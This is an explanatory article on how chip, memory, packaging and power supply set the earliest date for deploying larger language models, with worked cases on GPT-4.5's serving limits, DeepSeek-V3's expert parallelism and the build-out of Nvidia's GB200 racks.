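# When hardware supply allows the next class of AI model to be deployed

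## Why hardware sets an earliest date for a larger model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, by running the text so far through a very large set of stored numbers, called parameters or weights. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have improved their models partly by making them larger. A larger model takes more chips, memory and electricity to create and to run for customers, and all of these take months or years to supply. These waiting times determine the earliest date a model of a given size can reach the public in quantity, though a company may release it later.

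For questions of hardware, the useful meaning of a "class" of AI models is a group with roughly the same number of parameters and the same training compute. People in the industry also use the word to compare ability. When Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, Musk called it "an Opus-class model", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, likening its ability to that of Anthropic's Opus line. Models of very different sizes can perform similarly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OLMo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, gets results comparable to those of Grok 4 on several benchmarks, although Grok 4 is nearly 90 times larger. The next class by size has tens of trillions of parameters, compared with perhaps ten trillion for the largest models of 2026.

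### Training, serving and memory

In training, the developer sets the model's weights by running trillions of tokens through it on one large cluster of chips, usually for some months, and adjusting the weights a little after each batch. Serving, also called inference, starts when the weights are finished and copies of the model begin to answer users. A developer trains a model once, with no customer waiting for the next step, but serves it for as long as it is on sale. Serving has to be quick, and the work grows with the number of users.

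To produce each token, the chips must read the weights that token uses. Ordinary storage is far too slow for this, so the weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. The H100, the Nvidia chip most widely used for inference, has 80 gigabytes of HBM and reads it at 3.35 terabytes a second, according to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*. Reading all of that memory once therefore takes about 24 milliseconds.

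The same memory has to hold a KV cache for every conversation in progress. The cache stores intermediate results for the text so far, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the entire conversation for each new token. All users share one copy of the weights, but each conversation has its own cache, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

Most large models no longer use all their weights on every token. Their designers divide much of the model into blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Total parameters are all the numbers the model stores, active parameters are those that process any one token, and sparsity is the ratio of total to active. Nvidia publishes these figures for its Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion total and 55 billion active parameters, giving it a sparsity of 10 (Raschka, *Nemotron 3 Ultra Latent MoE*). But a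 server handles tokens from many users at once, and different tokens go to different experts, so all 550 billion parameters have to be in fast memory. Stored mostly at four bits each, they take up about 330 gibibytes, so the weights alone are more than four H100s can hold. A model with 30 trillion parameters would need at least 15 terabytes at four bits per parameter.

Extra experts improve a model while adding little computation, because the arithmetic per token depends on the active parameters and most of the added ones sit idle. The gain diminishes as experts are added. *Token economics* (2026) cites a research example in which a model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters was about as good as an ordinary model of 1.3 billion, so 64 times the total parameters reduced the active ones by a factor of about four. The extra parameters also occupy HBM that could have held KV caches,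 so each machine can serve fewer users. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, a forecaster who writes on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers will still keep adding total parameters until just before memory becomes a problem, since most of the cost lies elsewhere. If he is right, the memory of the hardware in service is a fair guide to the size of the largest models, provided that the developer also has the compute to train them.

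A model of this kind is too large to fit on a single chip. Engineers link chips into a scale-up system, a group connected closely enough to work as one machine. This can be a server with eight chips, a rack with 72, or one of Google's much larger pods. Links between scale-up systems are slower, so a model spread over too many systems becomes slow or expensive to serve.

"Chip" can mean either a compute die or a package, so chip counts can differ by a factor of two or more. A factory makes compute dies, which are single pieces of processor silicon, and a further process joins one or more of them with HBM stacks on a common base to form a package. Nvidia's current rack has 72 packages with two compute dies in each, or 144 dies. Analysts prefer to measure whole fleets in IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and losses. Nesov estimates that one of these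 racks draws 140 to 180 kilowatts, with perhaps a tenth more for networking, so a gigawatt of IT power can run about 5,000 to 6,500 racks.

### What has to arrive, and in what order

*Token economics* estimates that one rack produces about 128,000 tokens a second and concludes that serving at the scale of Google's Gemini takes about 1,000 racks. At 140 kilowatts each, those racks would draw 140 megawatts. The real requirement is surely higher, because the calculation assumes every rack is full all the time and counts only the work of writing answers, not of reading what users send. Nesov's own figure for a company with a large number of users is closer to a gigawatt.

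To assemble a fleet of that size, a company needs compute dies, HBM, the packaging that joins them, racks with their networking and cooling, buildings, and power. It also needs a trained model. Different firms supply these things, and having one doesn't help a company get another. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* describes a data centre that xAI was building in Memphis. The site was on course to be ready for its chips and Nvidia had allocated them, but xAI still had to raise the money to pay for them.

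The largest companies can get money more easily than hardware. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft had capital expenditures of $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). That spending shortens the wait for hardware only if suppliers have spare capacity, and there is little of it. Stanford HAI reports that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, whichever company designed it. Manufacturers build HBM from DRAM, a type of memory. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) cites an analyst's forecast that AI would take most of the world's DRAM production in 2026 and 69% of it in 2027.

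The price of an input does not show how much depends on it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel roughly estimated that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $50 billion, and that the lithography machines needed to print its chips cost about $1.2 billion. A company that is short of those machines cannot use the other $48.8 billion to make up for it.

Some of these steps have to happen in order, so their lead times add up. TSMC has to finish a die before anyone can package it, the package has to exist before it goes into a rack, and technicians test the rack before it carries users' traffic. Other steps can happen at the same time. While the factory makes the chips, builders can put up the hall, the utility can connect it, and the developer can train the model on older machines or on the first deliveries of the new ones. The earliest deployment date therefore depends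 on whichever chain of steps takes longest.

### The earliest-date rule

The reasoning so far gives a date for one hardware vendor. Many companies can buy from more than one, and such a company can take whichever path is complete first. So the earliest date for a company is the minimum, over the vendors it can buy from, of the maximum over the inputs that each vendor's path needs:

earliest date = min over vendors *v* of ( max over inputs *i* of *t*(*v*, *i*) )

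Here *t*(*v*, *i*) is the date by which enough of input *i* has arrived for vendor *v*'s systems, not the date the first unit arrives.

In a hypothetical case, vendor A sells an established rack that takes twelve months from the day of the order: five for the dies, three for packaging, and four for assembly and testing. Vendor B has a new design that goes through the same first two steps but then needs another 22 months before enough racks are running.

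| Input | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Enough working racks | 12 | 30 |
| Building with power | 20 | 20 |
| Trained model | 15 | 15 |
| Everything present (maximum) | 20 | 30 |

A company that can buy from both vendors could deploy after 20 months, while one that can buy only from B could deploy after 30 months. If vendor A delivers its racks three months sooner, neither company can deploy earlier, because the building still takes 20 months. If the building is ready after 14 months rather than 20, the company that can buy from both vendors can deploy only five months earlier, because it then has to wait for the model. The company that can buy only from B still can't deploy until month 30.

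The rule makes simplifications that matter when it is applied to real dates. It assumes that a company serves the model on one vendor's hardware, but a company that buys from both might have enough in total before it has enough from either. It also treats the vendors' dates as independent, but TSMC packaging capacity that goes to Google is unavailable to Nvidia. How much hardware is enough also depends on the company, since one with a tenth of the users needs far fewer racks and can be ready much earlier with the same type of hardware.

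### Three dates that go by the name of deployment

A forecast for "deployment" can refer to any of three events, which may lie a year or more apart. The earliest is a first demonstration, when the developer or a few outside testers can run the model. This needs only a handful of scale-up systems. A restricted or expensive release may follow, in which customers can use the model but a high price, a usage limit or a list of approved buyers keeps demand within what the available machines can serve. The last is deployment as a flagship, when the model becomes the strongest one that a company offers to all its users at an ordinary price and speed. Only flagship deployment needs the full fleet, and the rule is meant to find its date.

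The second event can be hard to tell from the third, because companies also restrict models for reasons other than hardware. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to all customers and, at the same price, Claude Mythos 5.2 to verified organisations only. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology in Mythos, so a shortage of chips cannot explain the difference in access. OpenAI likewise limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. The reason for restricting the first Mythos model is less clear. In the spring of 2026, according to Second Thoughts, nobody outside Anthropic could use it except for cybersecurity work, and Anthropic was also tightening usage limits because demand had exceeded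 its computing capacity. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the restriction on Mythos was due to the shortage of capacity.

"Ordinary price" has also become harder to define. For a few years after ChatGPT launched in 2022, the best models were free or cost $20 a month. Second Thoughts reports that its author now pays $200 a month each to Anthropic and OpenAI. It seems more sensible to let the ordinary price rise with the market, and to ask whether any customer who pays it can use the model without rationing. Holding the price at its earlier level might imply that neither company has a flagship any more.

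### 2027 or 2029

In late 2025, Nesov concluded that Google and Anthropic could have flagship models with tens of trillions of parameters by late 2026 or early 2027. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and links them into pods with far more shared HBM than an Nvidia rack has. It was due to bring roughly a gigawatt or more of the newest generation into service during 2026, for itself and for Anthropic, which also runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips. OpenAI, xAI and Meta, so far as they depend on Nvidia, would have to wait for Rubin Ultra, a system Nvidia had announced for 2027, and then for data centres to install enough of it. In a comment in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, Nesov estimated that the installation would take until 2029, or perhaps late 2028.

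Two quantities account for most of the gap: how many scale-up systems one model can span, and how long a new system takes to get from first deliveries to volume. Nesov's 2026 estimates are more favorable to Nvidia on both. They assume that a model can run across four of the ordinary Rubin racks that precede Rubin Ultra, and that the build-out takes one year. This gives a ceiling of 83 trillion parameters for 2027, well above the 30 trillion he expects that year's largest models to have. By these estimates, a company with only Nvidia hardware would not have to wait until 2029 for the next class, which contradicts his earlier argument.

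Google and Anthropic released new top models in November 2026, within Nesov's window, but outsiders cannot tell from the releases whether these models are larger. Stanford HAI reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI no longer disclose the parameter counts of their most resource-intensive models. Published counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, largely because the companies with the biggest models stopped reporting them.

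Most of the exceptions are outside those three companies. Musk told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. He also promised it for early 2026, but in July his company was still presenting Grok 4.5 as its smartest model. TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an article on ten-trillion-parameter models, gives figures for two Chinese models: 3.5 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

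The sizes of the other models are only estimates. Nesov starts with the power of the cluster that probably trained a model and calculates how much arithmetic it could do in three months. He then derives the number of active parameters that would make best use of that arithmetic, and multiplies it by an assumed sparsity of 8 to get the total. His estimate for 2026 is 10 trillion parameters, with Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the likely example. TMTPost puts Mythos 5 at 8 trillion, but its opening summary gives no method, and it attributes the model to OpenAI.

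## GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3: how memory limits the model a system can serve

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model yet, on 27 February 2025. About seven weeks later, it told developers that they would lose access to the model in July. OpenAI has not disclosed the parameter count, but the high price and early withdrawal suggest that the model was too large for the servers of the time. Memory can limit a model's size because the weights have to fit in it and the chips have to read them fast enough that users don't wait too long for each word.

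### The price and withdrawal of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 first to Pro subscribers and paying developers, then to Plus and Team subscribers a week later. In *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), it called the model "very large and compute-intensive" and said it did not replace GPT-4o, its widely used model at the time. OpenAI also warned that it might not keep offering GPT-4.5 to developers through its API, because it had to balance supporting current models against building future ones. Serving GPT-4.5 probably took machines that OpenAI wanted for other work.

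Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5. GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025), so GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much for input and 15 times as much for output. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* rates the model's speed as "Medium" and gives no figure in tokens per second.

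In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* announced that GPT-4.5 would stay in the API only until 14 July 2025, because the new model did as well or better on many key capabilities "at much lower cost and latency". Paying ChatGPT users kept GPT-4.5 for almost another year. On 28 May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company listed it among older models with limited usage and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT for 27 June. OpenAI could serve GPT-4.5 to a limited group for 16 months, but never made it the flagship.

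Glenn Lockwood, who had worked at Microsoft on the clusters that train such models, used the price to estimate how much hardware the model needed (*AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, 2026). He doesn't name GPT-4.5, but his dates and price ratio match it. He reasons that if OpenAI's profit margin was no higher on this model than on GPT-4o, a price 15 times higher means 15 times as many GPUs per token. He assumes that one copy of GPT-4o ran on a single server of eight H100s, which would have avoided the slower network between servers. One copy of the larger model would then have needed about 120 GPUs, or 15 servers.

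The estimate of 15 times the hardware per token is more reliable than the estimate of 15 servers. Price reflects chip time, and a token can take 15 times as much chip time either because the model occupies 15 times as many chips or because the same chips serve far fewer users at once. Lockwood also uses the price of output, and the same argument applied to the price of input would give 30 servers. OpenAI may also have set a high price partly to limit demand for a model it could serve only in small quantities, in which case the margin was not the same. The true number of servers could easily be half or double his estimate.

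### Whether the gains were worth the cost

Lockwood himself thinks the problem was that GPT-4.5 was not good enough to justify what it cost to train and run, rather than a temporary shortage of memory. The test results give this view some support. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o. It answered 62.5% of the factual questions on the SimpleQA test correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, and human testers preferred it in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of request. But OpenAI already sold o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, trained to write out long working before it answers. OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 87.3% on the AIME mathematics test, compared with 36.7% for GPT-4.5, and 61% on the SWE-bench Verified programming test, compared with 38%.

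Outside testers saw the same pattern. Simon Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* cites a score of 45% on the Aider programming benchmark, below the 48% scored by DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, argued that making models larger was not the best use of computing power in 2025, because the reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4.5 on most problems. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) also quotes him as saying that this kind of training was only "waiting for reasoning to catch up".

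These comparisons are a little unfair to GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training. OpenAI expected larger models to be better foundations for reasoning. But a reasoning model writes far more tokens per answer, so a high cost per token is an even bigger obstacle. It is therefore hard to separate the hardware explanation from the explanation that the model was disappointing, because its gains might have been worth paying for at three times the price of GPT-4o.

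### How long one pass takes

In 2026 Nesov worked out a limit on model size that doesn't depend on prices. He starts with the speed a user should get and calculates how much memory the chips can read in the time available.

Nesov's target is 80 tokens a second for each user. A model that produces one token per pass through its weights would have 12.5 milliseconds for each pass. Multi-token prediction allows more time. A small extra module guesses several of the next tokens, and the full model checks them in one pass, keeping those that match its own predictions. Nesov assumes this triples the speed, so each pass yields three tokens on average and can take up to 37.5 milliseconds.

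During a pass, the chips have to read weights and KV caches from HBM. They can read all the memory stacks in a system at the same time, so reading the whole system takes no longer than reading one stack. A stack in Nvidia's GB200 holds 24 gigabytes and delivers about 1 terabyte a second, so reading one stack, or a full rack of 576, takes about 24 milliseconds, a time denoted *t*.

Sparsity does little to reduce this reading, because the many users in a pass together need nearly all the experts. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) estimates that with 64 requests in a pass, the system can skip only about 13% of the weights in a model like DeepSeek-V3.2, which selects eight of 256 experts for each token in most layers. If the experts were selected at random, a pass with 256 requests would read almost all the weights.

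When a model is too large for one scale-up system, engineers can connect several systems in a pipeline, each holding some of the layers. Nesov supposes that each system uses half of its memory for weights and half for KV caches. A request passes through the *N* systems in sequence and waits at each one while the chips read the weights. This takes *t*/2, where *t* is the time needed to read all of a system's memory. Reading the weights therefore takes *N* × *t*/2 in total.

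The caches take less. While one group of requests is at the first system, other groups are at the second, the third and so on, and each system reads only the caches of the group it is working on. That is one *N*th of the cache half. Over the whole pipeline, a request waits *N* times for one *N*th of *t*/2, which comes to *t*/2 however long the pipeline is. Together:

time for one pass = *N* × *t*/2 + *t*/2 = (*N* + 1) × *t*/2

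This has to be at most 37.5 milliseconds, so *N* + 1 can be at most 75 milliseconds divided by *t*. Three GB200 racks would take 48 milliseconds, which is too long, but two would take 36.

The size of the model follows from the length of the pipeline. A terabyte holds two trillion parameters at four bits each, but only half of the memory is for weights, so the limit is one trillion parameters per terabyte installed. If each system has *M* terabytes of HBM:

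largest model, in trillions of parameters = *N* × *M*

For a server of eight H100s, *t* is 20 milliseconds and 75/20 is 3.75. *N* has to be a whole number, so the pipeline can have two servers, and their 0.64 terabytes each can hold a model of about 1.3 trillion parameters. For GB200 racks, 75/24 is 3.1, which also allows two systems, but each has nearly 14 terabytes, so the limit is about 27 trillion parameters. Nvidia's Rubin chips go into the same Oberon type of rack, with 20.7 terabytes that they can read in 13 milliseconds. 75/13 is 5.8, so the pipeline can have four racks, which is why Nesov's 2026 estimates use four, and the model can have about 83 trillion parameters.

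### The limits for five systems

The table adds two intermediate products, the H200 and the GB300, and shows the formula's results for 8-bit weights and for a target of 40 tokens a second. Model sizes are in trillions of parameters.

| System | Full read (ms) | HBM (TB) | Systems in pipeline | Limit at 4 bits | Limit at 8 bits | Limit at 4 bits, 40 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 20 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
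| H200 server | 30 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| GB200 rack | 24 | 13.8 | 2 | 27.6 | 13.8 | 69 |
| GB300 rack | 36 | 20.7 | 1 | 20.7 | 10.4 | 62 |
| Rubin, Oberon rack | 13 | 20.7 | 4 | 83 | 41 | 207 |

More memory doesn't always allow a larger model. The GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200 but reads it no faster, and its limit on model size at 80 tokens a second is lower. Rubin has the same amount of memory as the GB300, but its limit is four times as high because it reads memory nearly three times as fast. For Nvidia's planned Kyber rack, the same formula gives a limit of 442 trillion.

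Because *N* must be a whole number, a small change in memory speed can change the limit substantially. Nesov uses the nominal speed of the H100's memory stacks to estimate that reading its full memory takes 20 milliseconds. The chip's published bandwidth implies 24, but the pipeline has two servers in both cases. The Rubin figure is more sensitive to the assumed speed, which is 2.75 terabytes a second for each memory stack. The industry standard for that generation requires only 2. At that speed, reading the full memory would take 18 milliseconds, and the limit would be three racks and 62 trillion parameters.

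The limit does not depend heavily on the equal split between weights and caches. Giving weights more of the memory means there is more to read at every stage, so fewer stages fit in the time allowed. If weights took three quarters of the memory, two GB200 racks would need 42 milliseconds, which is too long. The model would have to fit in one rack, and the limit would fall to about 21 trillion parameters. Three Rubin racks would hold 93 trillion, slightly more than four hold with the equal split.

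Cache size depends on the model's design. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 70 kilobytes per token, while Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, needs 516. Half the memory of a GB200 rack would hold the caches for nearly 1,000 conversations of 100,000 tokens each with DeepSeek-V3, and about 130 with Llama.

Storing each parameter in eight bits instead of four doubles the space it takes, which halves every limit. Developers have moved steadily towards fewer bits. Most models once used 16, and DeepSeek trained V3 largely in eight. In tests on two smaller models, Zhao and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy by less than 0.25% relative to 16-bit training. At eight bits, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes. That is slightly more memory than an H100 server has, but it fits on one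 server of eight H200s, the machine used in *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025). At four bits, the weights take up about 336 gigabytes. vLLM's *DeepSeek V3*, a guide for a widely used serving program, shows how to run that version on four B200 GPUs.

So 4-bit serving is possible for a model of that size. Nesov says the very largest models might need eight bits. That alone would not change his forecasts, because the GB200 limit of 13.8 trillion parameters is still above the 10 trillion he estimates for 2026, and Rubin's 41 trillion is above the 30 trillion he expects for 2027.

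His assumption about multi-token prediction is more optimistic. DeepSeek-V3 predicts one extra token per pass. Zhao and colleagues report that this prediction was right 80% to 90% of the time, which made the model 1.8 times as fast. To become three times as fast, a model has to predict further ahead and still be right most of the time. With a speed-up of 1.8, a pass can take at most 22.5 milliseconds. A single GB200 rack would reach 75 tokens a second, narrowly missing the target, and the Rubin limit would drop to two racks and 41 trillion parameters. If the model also needed 8-bit weights, the Rubin limit would be about 21 trillion parameters, too low for Nesov's 2027 model.

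A company could still serve that model at a lower speed. At 40 tokens a second, the limits are two to four times as high, because reading the caches takes the same time and all the extra time can go to reading weights. Actual speeds would be lower than these targets because the formula counts only the time spent reading memory. Nesov guesses that a system designed for 80 tokens a second might give users about 60 once it has also done the arithmetic and moved data between chips.

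### GPT-4.5 on the servers of early 2025

Nesov estimates that GPT-4.5 had about 7.2 trillion parameters, based on the computing power that OpenAI could have used to train it. At four bits per parameter, the model would take up 3.6 terabytes. When OpenAI released it, few if any GB200 racks were ready to serve it. The best machine OpenAI might have had in sufficient numbers was a server with eight B200s and 1.53 terabytes of HBM. Nesov calculates that the model would need five of these servers in a pipeline, and its weights would fill 47% of their memory. One pass would take 68 milliseconds, so users would get at most 44 tokens a second even if multi-token prediction tripled the speed.

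On H100s it would have been slower still. If half the memory held weights, the model would fill 12 servers, and the formula gives about 23 tokens a second, or 19 for the 15 servers in Lockwood's estimate. Those 15 servers would have room for 9.6 trillion parameters, so Lockwood's estimate from the price and Nesov's from the training compute are at least of the same order of magnitude. Both are estimates, and a speed rating of "Medium" can't confirm them. Nesov accepts that if GPT-4.5 ran faster than he calculates, it was probably smaller than he thinks.

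On a single GB200 rack, GPT-4.5's weights would take up about a quarter of the memory, and one pass would take at most 24 milliseconds, enough for 125 tokens a second with the same speed-up. As these racks became more common, OpenAI could have served the model quickly and much more cheaply, and could have given it the reasoning training it lacked. It did not release such a version, and Nesov has no explanation for this. Memory can explain the price and the restricted launch, but not why OpenAI let the model lapse once better hardware arrived. The view that the gains were too small seems more convincing there.

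### DeepSeek-V3 on forty servers

Nesov's limit also assumes that each layer of the model stays inside a single scale-up system. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already described a counterexample. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed DeepSeek-V3, served the model on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. It used groups of four servers to read users' input and groups of at least 40 servers, or 320 GPUs, to write the answers. Nesov's formula would allow a pipeline of two such servers.

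DeepSeek spread the model across 320 GPUs to cut the reading time. Far fewer would have been enough to hold it, since the weights take up less than 3% of the roughly 25 terabytes of HBM that the 320 GPUs have together. In each layer with experts, every GPU holds one expert: 256 GPUs hold the experts that the model chooses from, and the other 64 hold extra copies of the busiest experts or copies of a shared expert that every token uses. This arrangement is called expert parallelism.

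The servers in a pipeline work on a request one after another, so their reading times add up. With expert parallelism, all the GPUs work on the same layer at once and each reads only its own expert, so adding servers makes the reading faster. Using many servers also combines tokens from many users, so each expert processes a reasonable number of tokens every time a GPU reads it. The model's attention part, which uses the KV caches, runs separately in groups of four GPUs.

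This creates a lot of traffic between servers. In each layer, a GPU has to send each token's data to the nine GPUs that hold the token's experts, eight chosen and one shared, and then collect the results. The next layer can't start on a token until its results are back. With two transfers per layer and 61 layers, each pass requires about 120 transfers.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how long the exchanges take on InfiniBand, the network that connects DeepSeek's servers. They assume 32 tokens per GPU. The data for each token consists of about 7,000 numbers, sent out at one byte each and returned at two. A GPU's network link carries 50 gigabytes a second, so one layer needs:

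(1 + 2) bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 0.121 milliseconds

DeepSeek alternates between two batches of requests, so one can use the network while the other uses the chips. Each layer therefore takes twice as long, about 0.242 milliseconds, and 61 layers take 14.76 milliseconds. That allows at most 67 tokens a second before any multi-token prediction, assuming that the link runs at full speed and computation adds no time. In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues use 40 gigabytes a second as a more realistic link speed, which would raise the time for 61 layers to about 18.5 milliseconds.

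Both times are well within Nesov's limit of 37.5 milliseconds, and also within the 22.5 milliseconds allowed with DeepSeek's own speed-up of 1.8. So the network between servers need not prevent a model of this size from generating 80 tokens a second. DeepSeek-V3 could reach a similar speed on a single H200 server, but spreading it across servers lets each GPU serve more users.

A fast link inside a rack removes most of the delay. For the GB200 rack, whose 72 packages exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second, Zhao and colleagues calculate 0.82 milliseconds for the whole pass, or about 1,200 tokens a second. They stress that nobody has tested this figure. Even if real hardware were far slower, expert parallelism would be much easier inside the rack than between racks.

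### Whether larger models could do the same

Nesov deliberately excludes the DeepSeek design because he thinks developers probably can't keep its restrictions in the largest models. In DeepSeek-V3, for example, DeepSeek limited traffic during training by sorting the experts into eight groups, putting each group on its own server, and letting each token use experts on at most four servers. As a result, the model can't always pick the eight experts that would suit a token best.

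He also doubts that the network delay would stay tolerable, because every layer adds two exchanges, and larger models tend to have more layers and more data per token. As a rough calculation, doubling both the number of layers and the width of each one, with everything else in proportion, would increase DeepSeek-V3 from 671 billion parameters to more than 5 trillion. The exchanges would take four times as long, about 59 milliseconds on the same network, well over the 37.5 allowed. A network twice as fast would reduce this to about 30 milliseconds, within the limit. Whether the delay stays tolerable therefore depends on whether the links between racks improve as quickly as the models grow.

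Nesov also argues that few developers would want to try. Extra experts bring diminishing gains, and he doesn't expect a company to accept slower or much more expensive tokens in return. He does not rule out larger models that run in some other way. His figures are better understood as the size above which adding parameters makes tokens slower or much more expensive than as the size at which serving becomes impossible.

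Tests published since then show that expert parallelism between servers works well, at least for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek later reduced its unit from 40 servers to 18, or 144 GPUs. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), each GPU then held two ordinary experts and the shared one, and produced an average of 1,850 tokens a second. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an independent copy of the system on 12 servers of H100s. With 2,000-token inputs, it produced 22,300 output tokens a second per server, or about 2,800 per GPU, which the engineers considered nearly equal to DeepSeek's own results.

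These figures measure a machine's total output, but Nesov's limit concerns the speed each user gets. A system can reach a high total by serving hundreds of people slowly. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) argues that the 320-GPU units in DeepSeek's original design congest the network, making delays longer and harder to predict, so a service may fail to keep its promised speed. Step-3's own design puts attention and experts on separate GPUs and needs only 32. The paper is promoting a competing model and relies on earlier work for its claim about congestion, but DeepSeek's own move to a smaller unit gives the criticism some support.

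The premise that reading memory takes most of the time has better support. *Think Before You Grid-Search* analyses a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 on two servers of Nvidia H20 chips, which have fast memory but comparatively little computing power. When the system generates answers for 64 users at once, memory traffic takes longer than the arithmetic, and most of that traffic comes from the weights. With 8,000 tokens in each conversation, the caches total about 37 gigabytes, compared with 671 gigabytes for the weights. The researchers measured the network's speed on a real cluster but took the chips' speed from data sheets, so the result is partly a calculation.

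None of this work involved a model with more than 671 billion parameters. Nesov's claim that the method will not work for models with tens of trillions is plausible but untested. If he is wrong, companies that depend on Nvidia would benefit, because they could spread a very large model over many ordinary racks instead of waiting for bigger racks. A model with 10 trillion parameters hardly needs the method. At four bits per parameter, its weights take up 5 terabytes, so one GB200 rack can hold them with almost two thirds of its memory to spare, and a company only needs enough of those racks.

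## Nvidia's GB200 rack: how long a new system takes to reach volume

Customers could rent Nvidia's GB200 racks starting in February 2025. In late 2025, Nesov judged that OpenAI still didn't have enough of these racks to serve a larger model to all its users, and wouldn't until mid to late 2026. The build-out lag is the time between a system's first deliveries and the point when enough of it is running to serve a flagship model. Any forecast for a later system has to assume a value for this lag, and the GB200 is a well-documented case for measuring it.

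### From announcement to the first large sites

Nvidia (2024) announced its Blackwell generation of chips, including the GB200 NVL72 rack, on 18 March 2024. It expected its partners to have Nvidia's version of the systems "later this year". In May its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that Blackwell would start shipping in the second quarter, according to Quartz. Nvidia's second quarter ended in late July and its fourth in late January.

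Nvidia shipped only samples in the second quarter. In early August, news reports described a technical problem with the chip and a delay of three months or more, according to CRN's *Nvidia*. On 28 August, Nvidia acknowledged that it had changed the chip's mask, the patterned plate used to print circuits on silicon, Fortune (2024) reported. The change was meant to raise the yield, the share of dies that work. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, wrote in commentary quoted by Fierce Sensors that the production ramp was scheduled to begin in the fourth quarter and continue into the next financial year.

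CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, demonstrated a GB200 system in November 2024. According to TechTarget, Blackwell was released in early December and brought in $11 billion of revenue in the quarter ending 26 January 2025. Nvidia called this the fastest product ramp in its history. The revenue figure covers all Blackwell products, including ordinary eight-chip servers, so we can't tell from it how many racks Nvidia had sold.

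On 4 February 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced that it was the first cloud provider to make GB200 racks generally available. Three weeks later, Nvidia (2025) reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were also bringing GB200 systems to their cloud regions. The first installations were small. Buck's *Thousands of NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs Now Live at CoreWeave* describes racks that Cohere, IBM and Mistral AI were already using. Five thousand of these GPUs would fill about 70 racks and draw roughly 10 megawatts.

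Much larger sites existed by November 2025. Nesov counted 200 megawatts at OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas and 300 megawatts at Microsoft's Fairwater data centres. He expected Abilene to reach a gigawatt around summer 2026.

| Stage | Date | Months from first deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | March 2024 | −9 |
| Samples of the chip | May to July 2024 | −7 to −5 |
| First deliveries | December 2024 | 0 |
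| First general cloud access | February 2025 | 2 |
| Sites of 200 to 300 MW | November 2025 | 11 |
| First gigawatt site (Nesov's forecast) | mid-2026 | about 18 |

### Two values for the lag

In late 2025 Nesov proposed a rule that a new system takes 6 to 9 months to get from first deliveries to the first public cloud instances, then another 12 to 18 months until there is enough of it for a large user base. The total is 18 to 27 months.

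His mid-2026 estimates of model size allow only one year from a system's release for it to reach volume, which puts the GB200 in 2025 and the ordinary Rubin racks in 2027. Switching between the two values moves a forecast by 6 to 15 months.

The first stage of the longer rule doesn't fit the GB200 very well. CoreWeave's general availability came only two months after the December release. Counting from the samples of mid-2024 makes the interval six to nine months, but those chips were for customers to test, and a company can't serve a model on a few samples. Nesov dates the first meaningful cloud access to spring 2025, a little later than CoreWeave's announcement, and there were sightings of the rack during 2024. If the first stage starts in November and ends with access in April or May, it lasts five or six months.

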